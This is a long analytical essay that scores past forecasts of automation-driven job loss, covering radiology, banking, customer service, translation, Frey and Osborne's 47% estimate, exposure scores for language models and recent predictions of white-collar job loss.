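AI has saved less time than this in practice, partly because most tools are narrow. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of models but only a minority of scans. A tool's accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose data was not used to train it, because equipment and record-keeping differ between hospitals. Developers tend to train on clear images with undisputed diagnoses, which are the easiest cases for doctors. One radiologist described a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

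Good trial results had already proved misleading in breast screening. In 1998, American regulators approved software to help radiologists read mammograms, after trials in which it made them more accurate. By 2010 it was used on about 74% of the country's mammograms. A study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics using the software did 20% more biopsies but detected no more cancer. In an experiment, specialists who used it caught about half of the cancers, while a group without it caught 68%. Many of those using it seemed to assume that an image without a warning showed no cancer.

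This obstacle is shrinking. NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026) reports that Merlin, a general model for CT scans, outperformed similar automated tools. The abdominal model from Hangzhou stayed accurate on data from several hospitals, and radiologists who used it found about 10% more of the disease present. Neither result comes from years of routine use, where the mammogram software failed.

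Law and insurance also keep a doctor involved. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers in the US, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Regulators require developers of software that works without a doctor to prove that it will reject any image it isn't competent to read, and developers who retrain a model need new approval. Malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. The maker of IDx-DR, an eye-disease screener and one of the few tools allowed to work alone, promises to cover damages. As of early 2026, radiology accounted for 1,041 of the 1,357 AI devices approved in the US, but nearly all of them assist a doctor.

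Finally, cheaper and faster reading can lead doctors to order more scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 98% more productive on CT scans within a year, partly because the scanners were also improving. None lost their jobs. In the US, the amount of imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, as doctors who could get results in half the time ordered scans they would once have skipped. Hinton now gives this as the first reason he was wrong. This effect cannot explain all of the recent growth, since the population has aged and more Americans have health insurance.

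Gans argues that radiology was the job most clearly at risk, so its survival should make people more confident about other jobs. But hospitals have rarely let AI read scans alone, so the last decade is much weaker evidence about AI taking over a task than about AI assisting with one. If AI did all the reading and radiologists' other work stayed the same, the current caseload would require 64 radiologists for every 100 employed now if reading takes 36% of their time, and 30 if it takes 70%. To keep everyone employed, the caseload would have to grow by more than half in the first scenario and more than triple in the second.

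### iKang

At one Chinese company, AI did cut the number of radiologists. iKang Healthcare runs more than 150 clinics that mostly do annual check-ups for employers. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) describes how the company reorganised its image reading. Each clinic used to have two or three radiologists to read its scans, about 400 across the company. iKang began testing AI in 2021 and extended it to every clinic in 2025. The AI now marks suspicious areas first, then a radiologist in one of 16 regional centres checks the marks, looks over the rest of the scan and makes the final judgment.

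By iKang's own figures, the number of radiologists fell from 400 to 160 while the company went on reading about 8 million images a year, so each radiologist went from about 20,000 images a year to about 50,000. iKang estimates that AI halved reading time, which would account for a fall to about 200. The rest presumably came from pooling work across clinics, paying bonuses for extra reading, and keeping the more experienced staff. The company also says that misdiagnoses fell and that complaints dropped by about half from a small base.

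The terms of the formula were different at iKang than in American hospitals. Reading scans was almost the whole job for iKang's radiologists, since a general physician wrote the final report and other doctors gave the follow-up care. Contracts with employers determined the number of scans, so faster reading did not lead to many more. A radiologist still reviewed every scan, so the company did not need permission for AI to work alone. Hinton has said that he based his idea of the job on a former student who did nothing but interpret scans and "never talked to people". His forecast fits iKang's radiologists fairly well, but it would have been better if he had said which radiologists he meant.

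The case shows a fall at one company, not across the occupation. Some of the 240 who left may have found work in hospitals, which can be short of staff even while other employers make cuts. There is also a shortage of the technologists who operate the scanners, whom Hinton never mentioned. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco area has about 2,920 of them, roughly 600 fewer than expected for a labour market of its size.

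### Bank staff

Several bankers forecast that technology would shrink their industry. Antony Jenkins, who had just left as head of Barclays, said in November 2015 that the number of branches and of people in financial services might fall by as much as 50% over ten years, and by at least 20% in a milder scenario. In March 2016 analysts at Citi forecast that banks in the US and Europe would cut about 30% of their staff by 2025, which was about 770,000 jobs in the US and nearly a million in Europe. Vikram Pandit, a former head of Citigroup, said in September 2017 that 30% of banking jobs could disappear within five years, and mentioned AI and robotics as causes.

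| Forecast | Deadline | Approximate outcome | Verdict | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenkins: branches down at least 20% | November 2025 | UK: down by more than half | True on time | – |
| Jenkins: financial-services staff down at least 20% | November 2025 | UK: little changed, at about 1.1 million | Not true | At least 1.1 |
| Citi: US bank staff down 30% | 2025 | Little changed | Not true | At least 1.1 |
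| Citi: European bank staff down 30% | 2025 | EU: down 10% to 15% | Not true | At least 1.1 |
| Pandit: 30% of banking jobs gone | September 2022 | US: slightly up | Not true | At least 1.8 |

Citi expected bank job losses to speed up from 2% a year to 3%. Its starting figure for American banks and other lenders was about 2.6 million employees in 2015, and they employed about the same number ten years later. European banks, which had been cutting staff since the 2008 financial crisis, kept doing so as Citi predicted, but at a slower pace than before.

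Jenkins was right about branches but wrong about staff, because staff numbers depend less on branch numbers than he assumed. British banks have closed about 6,000 branches since 2015. In the US, the number of branches fell from about 93,000 to about 76,000 over the decade, while the number of employees per branch rose. Branches closed because customers moved to websites and phone apps and because merging banks had overlapping branches. At the same time, banks hired more people for software, security and checks against fraud and money laundering. Most of the closures came before chatbots based on language models existed, so they are poor evidence for forecasts about AI.

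The forecast decline did occur among US bank tellers, whose number fell some 30%, from about 500,000 in 2015 to about 350,000 in 2024. Tellers had survived an earlier wave of automation. The economist James Bessen found that after cash machines spread, the number of tellers needed in the average urban branch fell from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004, but cheaper branches led banks to open 43% more of them. Together, these changes imply a fall of only 7% in the number of tellers. A conclusion in 2004 that automation did not threaten tellers would have been right for only a few years, because once customers stopped visiting branches, banks no longer had a reason to open more and the number of tellers dropped.

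Current forecasts are more modest. In late 2025, Morgan Stanley's analysts predicted that European banks would cut more than 200,000 jobs by 2030, about a tenth of the total, through AI and branch closures. It is too early to judge that forecast, but cuts at that rate would be faster than those of the last decade and much slower than Citi or Pandit expected.

### Customer service

Customer service looks easier to automate than radiology, since many enquiries are simple and no law requires a person to answer them. In August 2022 the research firm Gartner predicted that AI would fully handle 10% of contact-centre interactions by 2026, up from 1.6%, and would cut labour costs by $80 billion that year. It estimated that there were about 17 million agents worldwide.

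Neither forecast can be checked, because nobody counts interactions or savings worldwide. The one-in-ten forecast looks low next to the figures some companies publish, though those companies are likely to be the keenest users of AI. The savings forecast looks high. If automating a tenth of interactions saved a tenth of the labour cost, savings of $80 billion would imply a total labour cost of $800 billion, or about $47,000 per agent, far more than agents earn in India or the Philippines. Gartner also counted the time saved when AI handles part of a call, such as asking for a customer's name and policy number, which would explain some of the gap.

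The most quoted claim came from Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. According to its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the company had been using about 3,000 agents, employed by outside contractors. On those figures, the assistant handled two-thirds of the chats but did less than a quarter of the work. If an agent works 160 hours a month, each chat it handled would have taken an agent only about three minutes, which suggests that it mostly took the easy ones.

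In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had put too much weight on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it would recruit people again so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna kept the assistant, however, and by late 2025 said that it was doing the work of more than 850 agents, so the change did not prove that the experiment had failed, as many commentators claimed. Klarna's total staff, which excludes the contractors, had fallen from about 5,500 in 2022 to under 3,000, mostly because it did not replace people who left. Its claim about the share of tasks the assistant handled was plausible, but it was wrong to infer that a company could do without human agents.

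The Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs in 2025 after introducing an AI voice system, then reversed the decision within weeks when calls turned out to be rising. By contrast, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling so many enquiries. Salesforce sells such agents, so it had a motive to credit AI, though the cut was large.

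The US had about 2.9 million customer-service representatives in 2022 and about 2.7 million in May 2024, a fall of roughly 5%, while total employment grew. The BLS expects a further fall of about 5% by 2034. Some of this work has moved abroad. The outsourcing industry in the Philippines, which includes many call centres, grew from about 1.6 million workers in 2022 to 1.8 million in 2024. Modest gains in speed would also produce a fall of about 5%. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied about 5,000 agents at a software company and found that an AI assistant let them resolve 14% more problems an hour. If enquiries did not grow, a company with that gain would need about 88 agents for every 100 it had before.

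In the 2026 interview, Hinton went further and said that AI would replace all call-centre agents. He argued that demand for their work is "not so elastic", meaning that cheaper calls would not lead people to complain much more often. This economic argument is sound, and it also explains iKang, but he gave no date, so the forecast cannot be scored. His interviewer replied that when AI takes the password resets, the calls left for people get longer, and companies find it worth spending more time on them. Klarna's figures fit that reply for now, but it will no longer hold if AI learns to handle the difficult calls too.

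### Translators

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated some 60 Russian sentences into English with a 250-word vocabulary. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that within three to five years machines might well be translating between several languages in important fields. In 1966 a committee advising the US government concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation, and funding collapsed. By 1970 the US Air Force was using a program to get the gist of Russian scientific texts, and in the 2010s free online translation became good enough for everyday use. The verdict is "true later", with a delay ratio of about 3 if rough translation counts and 11 or more if the translation has to read well.

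A later and much more accurate forecast came from a 2016 survey of AI researchers. Their median estimate was that machines would match an amateur translator, someone fluent in both languages but untrained, by about 2024, and large language models met that standard for widely spoken languages by then. Whether machines matched professionals was less clear. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had matched human translators on Chinese news, but Samuel Läubli and colleagues found that professional translators preferred the human version when they saw whole documents instead of single sentences. As with the mammogram software, the result depended heavily on how closely the test resembled the work.

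Employment of American interpreters and translators grew even as machine translation improved. In 2014 the BLS projected that it would rise by 29% in ten years, from about 61,000 to 79,000. By 2024 it had risen by 23%, to about 75,000, so a projection that took little account of better machines was only about 5% too high. The projection was this close partly because it grouped translators with interpreters, who work with speech, often face to face in courts, schools and hospitals. Law also plays a part, since a 2024 American rule requires a qualified person to check machine translations of critical medical documents.

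The decline shows up among people paid to translate text, many of them freelancers whom employment statistics count badly. In a survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, in January 2024, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI and 43% said it had reduced their income. Respondents chose whether to take part, so translators who had been harmed may be overrepresented. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes tried to measure the effect more directly by comparing American regions where people used machine translation more and less. They estimated in 2025 that it had prevented the creation of about 28,000 translation jobs between 2010 and 2023. If that is right, the occupation would have been more than a third larger without machine translation, although its headcount still rose throughout the period.

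## Forecasts that put a number on jobs at risk

Frey is better known for estimating in 2013, with Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher who was also at Oxford, that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) described these jobs as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Many people took the estimate as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

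### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Frey and Osborne started from O\*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks and skills of about 900 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked 70 occupations they felt sure they could classify. They labelled each one 1 if computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. Thirty-seven got a 1.

They then chose nine O\*NET ratings of abilities that they thought computers would lack for some time. These covered working with the hands in awkward places, creativity (such as originality) and social skill (such as negotiating or caring for people). A classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples, looked for a pattern linking the nine ratings to the labels. It gave each occupation a number $f$, which is higher the more the job resembles those labelled automatable, and turned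 it into a probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}.$$

The classifier converts a score $f$ into a probability of automation, so an $f$ of 0 gives 50%, 0.85 gives 70% and 4.6 gives 99%. Frey and Osborne ran it on 702 occupations with 138 million jobs, and called an occupation high-risk if its probability was at least 70%. High-risk occupations had 47% of the jobs, medium-risk ones 19% and low-risk ones 33%.

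Frey and Osborne tested their classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it score the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times. When it scored one job labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it gave the automatable job the higher score about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but the experts who assigned them could still have been wrong.

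Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, thought some of the labels were wrong. The group had labelled accountants and auditors fully automatable, although their tasks include interviewing staff and interpreting how well an organisation is doing. The instruction to assume enough data also left out the work of collecting it, which is a real part of many jobs.

Some of the ratings were also related to automation risk in the opposite direction from what Frey and Osborne expected. They chose manual dexterity because robots have little of it, so jobs that need a lot of it should have had a low probability of automation. But on a 100-point scale, high-risk jobs averaged 36 for manual dexterity and low-risk jobs averaged 22. The model gave roofers a 90% probability of automation and writers 4%.

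The 47% also depends heavily on the 70% cut-off, which is arbitrary. When Coelli and Borland repeated the calculation for employees only, 64% of jobs counted as high risk at a 50% cut-off, and 31% at a 90% cut-off.

Other researchers scored the tasks that individual workers reported doing, instead of whole occupations. Hyee, writing for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reports that this lowered the share of jobs at high risk to 10% in the US and 14% on average across the countries studied. These estimates may be too low, since Coelli and Borland point out that the survey behind this approach sorted workers into only 39 broad groups, which blurs the differences between occupations.

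### What the number was taken to mean

Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the cost of machines, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs. Their 47% is therefore an early exposure score, an estimate of how much work a technology could do.

They did not keep to this consistently. They wrote that readers could treat the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with high-probability occupations likely to go "relatively soon". They expected computers to replace most transport workers and office support staff in a first wave, followed by a plateau. According to Coelli and Borland, the apparent plateau is probably caused by the formula, which pushes scores towards 0 or 1 when about half of the labels are 1s.

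Newspapers left out the study's qualifications, and Coelli and Borland traced most headlines about robots taking nearly half of all jobs to it. Critics misread it too. *Oops* (2022), an article that the Washington think tank ITIF published to debunk the study, described it as an estimate that technology would probably eliminate 47% of US jobs in 20 years. The number also influenced policy. According to the New Statesman, one of the architects of Finland's 2017–2018 basic-income trial cited the study.

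Frey and Osborne's estimate, as worded, has no firm deadline or observable outcome, so it cannot be scored. In the popular version, 47% of jobs would disappear within a decade or two. If the deadline was one decade, it passed in 2023 and the forecast did not come true. The number of US employees rose from about 133 million in May 2013 to 155.5 million in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). If the deadline is two decades, the forecast is open until 2033, but about 65 million of the jobs that Frey and Osborne counted would have to disappear in the next seven years.

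### Whether the jobs at risk shrank

In 2022 Michael Handel, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, listed 27 occupations that well-known works on automation had used as examples of jobs under threat, including truck drivers, translators and lawyers. They made up about a fifth of US jobs. Employment in them grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than the 6.6% for all occupations.

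The BLS had projected growth of 7.8% for this group, which was almost exactly right, but only because large errors cancelled out. It got the direction wrong for ten of the 26 occupations that had both a projection and an outcome. It expected the number of programmers to fall by 3% and telemarketers by 11%, but they fell by 41% and 51%. It expected the number of customer-service representatives to grow by 18%, and it grew by 32%. Even the steep falls were poor evidence for automation. The BLS attributed the decline in telemarketers mostly to do-not-call lists and caller ID, and it expected offshoring to be the main reason for further losses among programmers.

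Handel also compared the popular forecast with past job losses. Losing 47% of jobs in 20 years means losing about 27% in each decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15% of occupations, which held 9% of jobs, shrank by 25% or more per decade.

His list came from examples in books and articles, and half of his period was over before Frey and Osborne published. Other researchers have compared high-risk and low-risk occupations more directly:

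| Test | Place and period | Growth in high-risk jobs | Growth in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgieff and Milanez | 21 countries, 2012–19 | 6% | 18% (low-risk jobs) |
| Coelli and Borland | US, 2013–18 | 7% | 11% (all other jobs) |
| Broady and colleagues | US, 2019–24 | –3% | 8% (low-risk jobs) |

Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, found that employment grew in all 21 countries, but more slowly in riskier jobs. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, are the only ones in the table who found an actual fall. Their result counts each of 70 occupations equally, regardless of size. Including fashion models, whose number rose by 131%, raises the high-risk average from –6% to –3%.

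In all three tests, the scores had the direction right. But Coelli and Borland found that an older, simpler method did better, which sorts jobs by whether the work is routine and whether it is mental or manual. Routine mental jobs, such as most clerical work, grew by about 1% over the five years, while the other groups grew by 11% to 12%. Once they took these categories into account, the Frey and Osborne score had no statistically significant link with growth.

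The model put personal care aides at high risk of automation, but their number grew from 1.1 million in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018. Home health and personal care aides are now the largest occupation in the US, with 4.3 million workers.

### What a rank correlation shows

Averages for groups depend on where the cut-offs lie and on outliers such as the fashion models. A rank correlation avoids both problems. It orders the occupations from least to most risky, orders them again from slowest to fastest growing, and measures how well the two orders match:

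$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of occupations and $d$ is the gap between an occupation's two ranks. If the riskier job always did worse, $\rho$ would be –1. If risk had nothing to do with growth, it would be about 0.

Broady and colleagues list the score and the employment change for each of their 70 occupations. Telemarketers are joint riskiest, with an average rank of 69.5, and had the lowest growth, rank 1, so $d$ is 68.5 and adds 4,692 to the sum. Fashion models are almost as risky, with a rank of 67, but grew fastest, rank 70, so they add only 9. Over all 70 occupations the sum is 70,050, which gives

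$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 70{,}050}{70 \times 4{,}899} \approx -0.23.$$

Jobs with higher risk scores did somewhat worse, but the score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the growth ranks. If the score and growth were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time. ITIF found a similar correlation, 0.26, between risk and job loss across a much larger set of occupations from 2013 to 2021.

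A rank correlation does not measure how many jobs were lost. If every occupation had grown, but those at higher predicted risk had grown less, $\rho$ would still be –1. Even a perfect correlation would therefore not support the claim that 47% of jobs will disappear, and it would not show that machines caused the differences in growth.

Office jobs that the model considered nearly certain to be automated show how much variation the weak correlation leaves:

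| Occupation | Probability of automation | Period | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | 2019–24 | –51% |
| Brokerage clerks | 98% | 2019–24 | –16% |
| New accounts clerks | 99% | 2019–24 | –12% |
| Loan officers | 98% | 2008–18 | –4% |
| Insurance underwriters | 99% | 2013–21 | +16% |
| Tax preparers | 99% | 2019–23 | +22% |

Tax preparers should be an easy case for forecasters, because tax software was on sale long before 2013. One author whom Handel quotes credited the leading program with doing the jobs of "hundreds of thousands of human tax preparers". But the official count of tax preparers has never reached 100,000. It fell by about 10% between 2008 and 2018, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had expected a 3% rise. A narrower BLS count, which excludes the self-employed, then grew from 66,670 in May 2019 to 81,650 about four years later. Both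 figures are rough, because the survey takes place in May and November, while employment in the industry peaks in February and falls by 70% to 80% by the summer.

The number of loan officers seems to depend more on how much banks lend than on software. It grew by 49% between 1999 and 2009, a decade that included a housing boom, and then fell slightly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects it to grow by 1% between 2025 and 2035. If that is right, an occupation that Frey and Osborne gave a 98% probability of automation will be about the same size in 2035, two years after their later date, as it is now.

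The fairest defence of the scores is that they were about automation, not employment. Scott Sampson, a professor at Brigham Young University, tried to test them against O\*NET's ratings of how automated each job is. He found that jobs that were more automated at the start tended to have smaller increases in automation afterwards. A model that learns which jobs look automatable may therefore pick out many whose automation has mostly happened already.

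### Forecasts of total jobs lost

Other organisations did give dates. The World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, surveys large employers and publishes forecasts of how many jobs will disappear and how many will be created. The table also covers forecasts by Forrester, a research firm, and the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation.

| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Verdict | Delay ratio |
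|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum: 7.1 million jobs lost and 2 million gained in 15 economies | 2016 | 2020 | Cannot be scored | – |
| Forum: 75 million jobs displaced and 133 million created | 2018 | 2022 | Cannot be scored | – |
| Forum: machines do 42% of task hours in surveyed industries | 2018 | 2022 | Not true | At least 1 |
| Forum: 85 million jobs displaced and 97 million created in 26 economies | 2020 | 2025 | Cannot be scored | – |
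| Forrester: robots and AI eliminate 6% of US jobs | 2016 | 2021 | Not true if net; cannot be scored if gross | At least 2 if net |
| Pew: 48% of experts expect technology to displace more jobs than it creates | 2014 | 2025 | Not true, on a plain reading | At least 1.1 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the difference between gross job loss, which counts every job that disappears, and net job loss, which subtracts the jobs that appear. Statistics offices measure both, but they don't record why a job disappeared. In an ordinary quarter, American private employers that are shrinking or closing cut 7 to 8 million jobs, and those that are growing or opening add slightly more. Over five years, gross losses in the United States alone come to about 150 million, more than the 85 million that the Forum forecast for 26 countries. Nobody can check the Forum's totals without knowing which losses machines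 caused.

*The AI Displacement Report Card* (DoDataThings, 2026) concluded that the Forum's forecast of 85 million displaced jobs was too high by at least a factor of ten, because AI had displaced only 200,000 to 300,000 people in the US. The newsletter gives no source for that count. Even a careful count of layoffs would miss the jobs that employers chose not to refill, and the Forum was forecasting the effect of machines in general, not only AI. The forecast may well have been far too high, but this comparison can't show that.

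The Forum also extrapolated its totals from much smaller numbers. In 2018 it surveyed companies with about 15 million employees, which expected to lose about 1 million jobs and gain 1.7 million. The Forum scaled these numbers up to large firms around the world, which gave 75 million jobs lost and 133 million gained, and presented the results as one possible set of estimates. Press coverage often quoted the losses without the gains. The Forum forecast a net increase of 58 million jobs in 2018 and 12 million in 2020. World employment has risen by much more than 12 million since 2020, but population growth and the recovery from the pandemic would have caused that anyway.

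One part of the 2018 forecast can be checked because the Forum asked about it again. Companies said in 2018 that machines did 29% of task hours and would do 42% by 2022. In the Forum's 2023 report, companies put the share at 34%, so by their own account it had risen 5 points instead of 13. Companies surveyed in 2020 expected 47% by 2025, but those surveyed for the 2023 report expected only 42% by 2027. All these figures are managers' estimates, not measurements.

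Forrester's 6% would have been about 9 million jobs. Forrester expected customer-service staff to lose their jobs first, and truck and taxi drivers later. If the 6% is a gross figure, it has the same problem as the Forum's. If it is a net figure, it is very hard to believe, since only about 6 million Americans were unemployed at the end of 2021 and total employment was higher than when Forrester made the forecast. The number of customer-service representatives had also grown slightly. In another 2016 forecast, Forrester predicted that 16% of US jobs would disappear by 2025 and that new jobs equal to 9% would appear, a net loss of 7%. Employment instead rose by roughly 10%.

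Pew asked 1,896 technology experts whether automation, AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025, and 48% said yes while 52% said no. Pew made no forecast of its own, and the experts chose whether to answer, so they may not represent the field. The question is hard to settle strictly because that requires counting the jobs that technology created. But US employment grew by nearly 20 million over the period and unemployment stayed low, so the 52% look right. Treated as a 48% probability, the split has a Brier score of 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 for saying 50%. The near-even split was a sign that the field didn't know, although headlines reported one half or the other.

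### Exposure to language models

The best-known scores of how exposed jobs are to large language models come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania. They rated individual tasks rather than whole occupations, and counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs for it without making the result worse. They estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

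Eloundou and colleagues gave no date and made a weaker claim than Frey and Osborne, because a person may still do the task, only in half the time. But when Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation, many people repeated the number as a forecast of job losses, as they had with Frey and Osborne's 47%.

Another approach uses records of what people do with AI. Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft analysed 200,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant in 2024. They scored occupations by how much of their work appeared in the conversations and how successfully Copilot helped. The results nearly reverse the 2013 scores for some jobs, as Broady and colleagues' comparison shows:

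| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Copilot score | Change in employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 4% | 0.45 | +4% |
| Mathematicians | 5% | 0.39 | –16% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 0.49 | –9% |
| Dishwashers | 77% | 0.02 | –8% |
| Roofers | 90% | 0.01 | +5% |

Frey and Osborne thought that creative and social skills would protect jobs for decades and that computers would mainly replace low-paid workers. But language models became good at writing and conversation, while robots are still poor at roofing. Within ten years, Frey and Osborne's probabilities were out of date as a guide to what machines could do. Telemarketing is one of the few occupations that score high on both measures. The number of telemarketers halved, but it had already halved in the decade before 2018.

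The newer scores have a mixed record as predictors of employment. Broady and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2024 employment grew by 4% in the occupations with the highest Copilot scores and fell by 1% in those with the lowest. But most of that period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. From May 2022 to May 2024, their figures imply growth of about 2% in the high-scoring occupations and 6% in the low-scoring ones. The low-scoring jobs, which are mostly manual, were still recovering from a deeper fall in the pandemic, so AI may not have caused the gap.

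The official survey behind these figures would also make a sudden fall in employment in an exposed occupation look gradual. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, each year's estimate combines six rounds of questionnaires over three years, so the May 2024 figure includes answers from before ChatGPT was released.

Payroll records can provide early evidence of job losses. The 2025 Stanford study of entry-level software jobs, by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, also covered other occupations. It found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records up to 2024. They found no effect on pay or hours, and could rule out average effects of more than about 2%. The two results are compatible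 if employers hire fewer beginners before they change anything for existing staff. As with software jobs, though, AI may not be the main cause of the decline in the Stanford study.

The average results are weak partly because the same exposure can help one job and hurt another. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) describes research by Huben Liu and colleagues, who compared the text of patents since 1850 with descriptions of the tasks in each job. From 1910 onwards, jobs with more exposure to new technology generally grew more slowly. But when technology could do only a few of a job's tasks, employment tended to rise, because workers could concentrate on the rest. They had already found the same pattern for AI between 2014 and 2023. A single score that averages over tasks hides this difference, because a job with 30% of every task exposed gets the same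 score as one with 30% of its tasks fully exposed.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans thinks forecasting from exposure scores is mostly impossible. In *Predicting AI job exposure*, he suggests checking whether a method would have worked for past technologies. Accountants should have been near the top of any list of jobs exposed to computers, yet their number kept rising, partly because cheap analysis led companies to want more of it. The US had about 1.1 million accountants and auditors in 2013, when Frey and Osborne's group labelled the job fully automatable, and about 1.45 million in 2025. Exposure scores can also underestimate the effect on a job. The internet barely changed what a good newspaper reporter does, but it destroyed the classified advertising that paid reporters' salaries. Nobody scoring jobs for exposure to smartphones in 2005 would have listed taxi drivers, because Uber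 didn't exist.

Evans argues that nobody knows whether clerical jobs are the most exposed overall, because the exceptions may be larger than the rule. Tests of Frey and Osborne's scores suggest he overstates this, since high-risk jobs grew more slowly in each one. His doubts about attaching numbers to particular jobs are better supported.

Liu and colleagues use a model to project that over the next five to ten years AI will lower demand for white-collar work relative to blue-collar work, most of all for jobs that need an average level of education. Future data can test this forecast, but because it concerns relative demand, it could come true even if the number of office jobs rises.

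## Forecasts of mass white-collar job loss since 2023

Since 2023, several executives and commentators have gone much further than Liu and colleagues, predicting that AI will take over a big part of white-collar work within a few years. The table lists the best-known of these forecasts and some from people who expect little change.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Made | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
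| kimmonismus, an anonymous X account | The Manus agent "will replace 50% of all white collar jobs" | About March 2025 | About September 2025 | Not true |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2025 | May 2030 | Still open |
| Jim Farley, Ford | AI will replace "literally half" of US white-collar workers | June 2025 | None given | Cannot be scored |
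| Emad Mostaque | AI will probably be able to do any screen-based job better and more cheaply | 2025 | December 2026 | Still open |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | AI will fully automate most white-collar tasks | February 2026 | August 2027 | Still open |
| Guive Assadi | Less than a 30% chance that US unemployment stays above 10% for six months | 2025 | 2030 | Still open |
| Peter McCrory, Anthropic | AI will not noticeably raise unemployment | July 2026 | July 2027 | Still open |
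| McKinsey | The US could create more jobs than automation replaces | September 2026 | 2036 | Still open |

### What the forecasters said

Manus is an AI agent that a Chinese start-up released in March 2025. The account kimmonismus wrote that with six more months of improvement it would replace half of all white-collar jobs. Jessica Taylor, who grades AI predictions every year, marked this prediction false in *2025 in AI predictions*, and its delay ratio is now at least 3.5. The prediction was never plausible as a forecast of headcount. Irwin and Brown (2026) report about 32 million white-collar jobs in the US in *1m+ missing jobs*. Removing half of them in six months would mean cutting 2.7 million a month, while all American employers lay off about 1.7 million people in a normal month.

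Amodei told the news site Axios on 28 May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). He gave no probability and did not define an entry-level white-collar job. It seems fair to treat this as a forecast with a deadline of May 2030, even though a statement that something "could" happen is never strictly wrong, because he has also said he would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the lost ones (Tawil, 2026, *The AI Labor Debate*). The one-year version has already failed, since unemployment was 4.3% in May 2026.

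Farley's forecast is equally bold but has no deadline. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) groups it with Amodei's among several similar warnings from company heads in 2025.

Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI, said that AI would probably do any job on the other side of a screen "better, faster, and cheaper by next year". This claim is about capability and could come true without anyone losing a job. It will almost certainly fail by its deadline of 31 December 2026, because a single screen-based job that AI cannot do would refute it, and in October OpenAI's own agents failed at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. Taylor's round-up also includes David Patterson, who said there was "zero chance" that AI capable of doing all jobs would fail to arrive by the end of 2026, a forecast that will earn a Brier score of 1 if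 it is wrong.

Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that he expected AI to reach human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". He named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, and said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" in 12 to 18 months, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*.

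Suleyman was much closer to being right about performance than about automation. GDPval, a test by OpenAI, consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take a professional seven hours on average. Tawil reports that on 220 of these tasks, expert judges preferred the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, to a person's or rated the two equal 83% of the time. But these tasks are self-contained and already written out. A 2025 Thomson Reuters report found that lawyers, accountants and auditors were using AI for specific jobs such as document review, with small gains in productivity. For Suleyman's forecast to come true, AI would have to do most of these professionals' tasks without them by August 2027.

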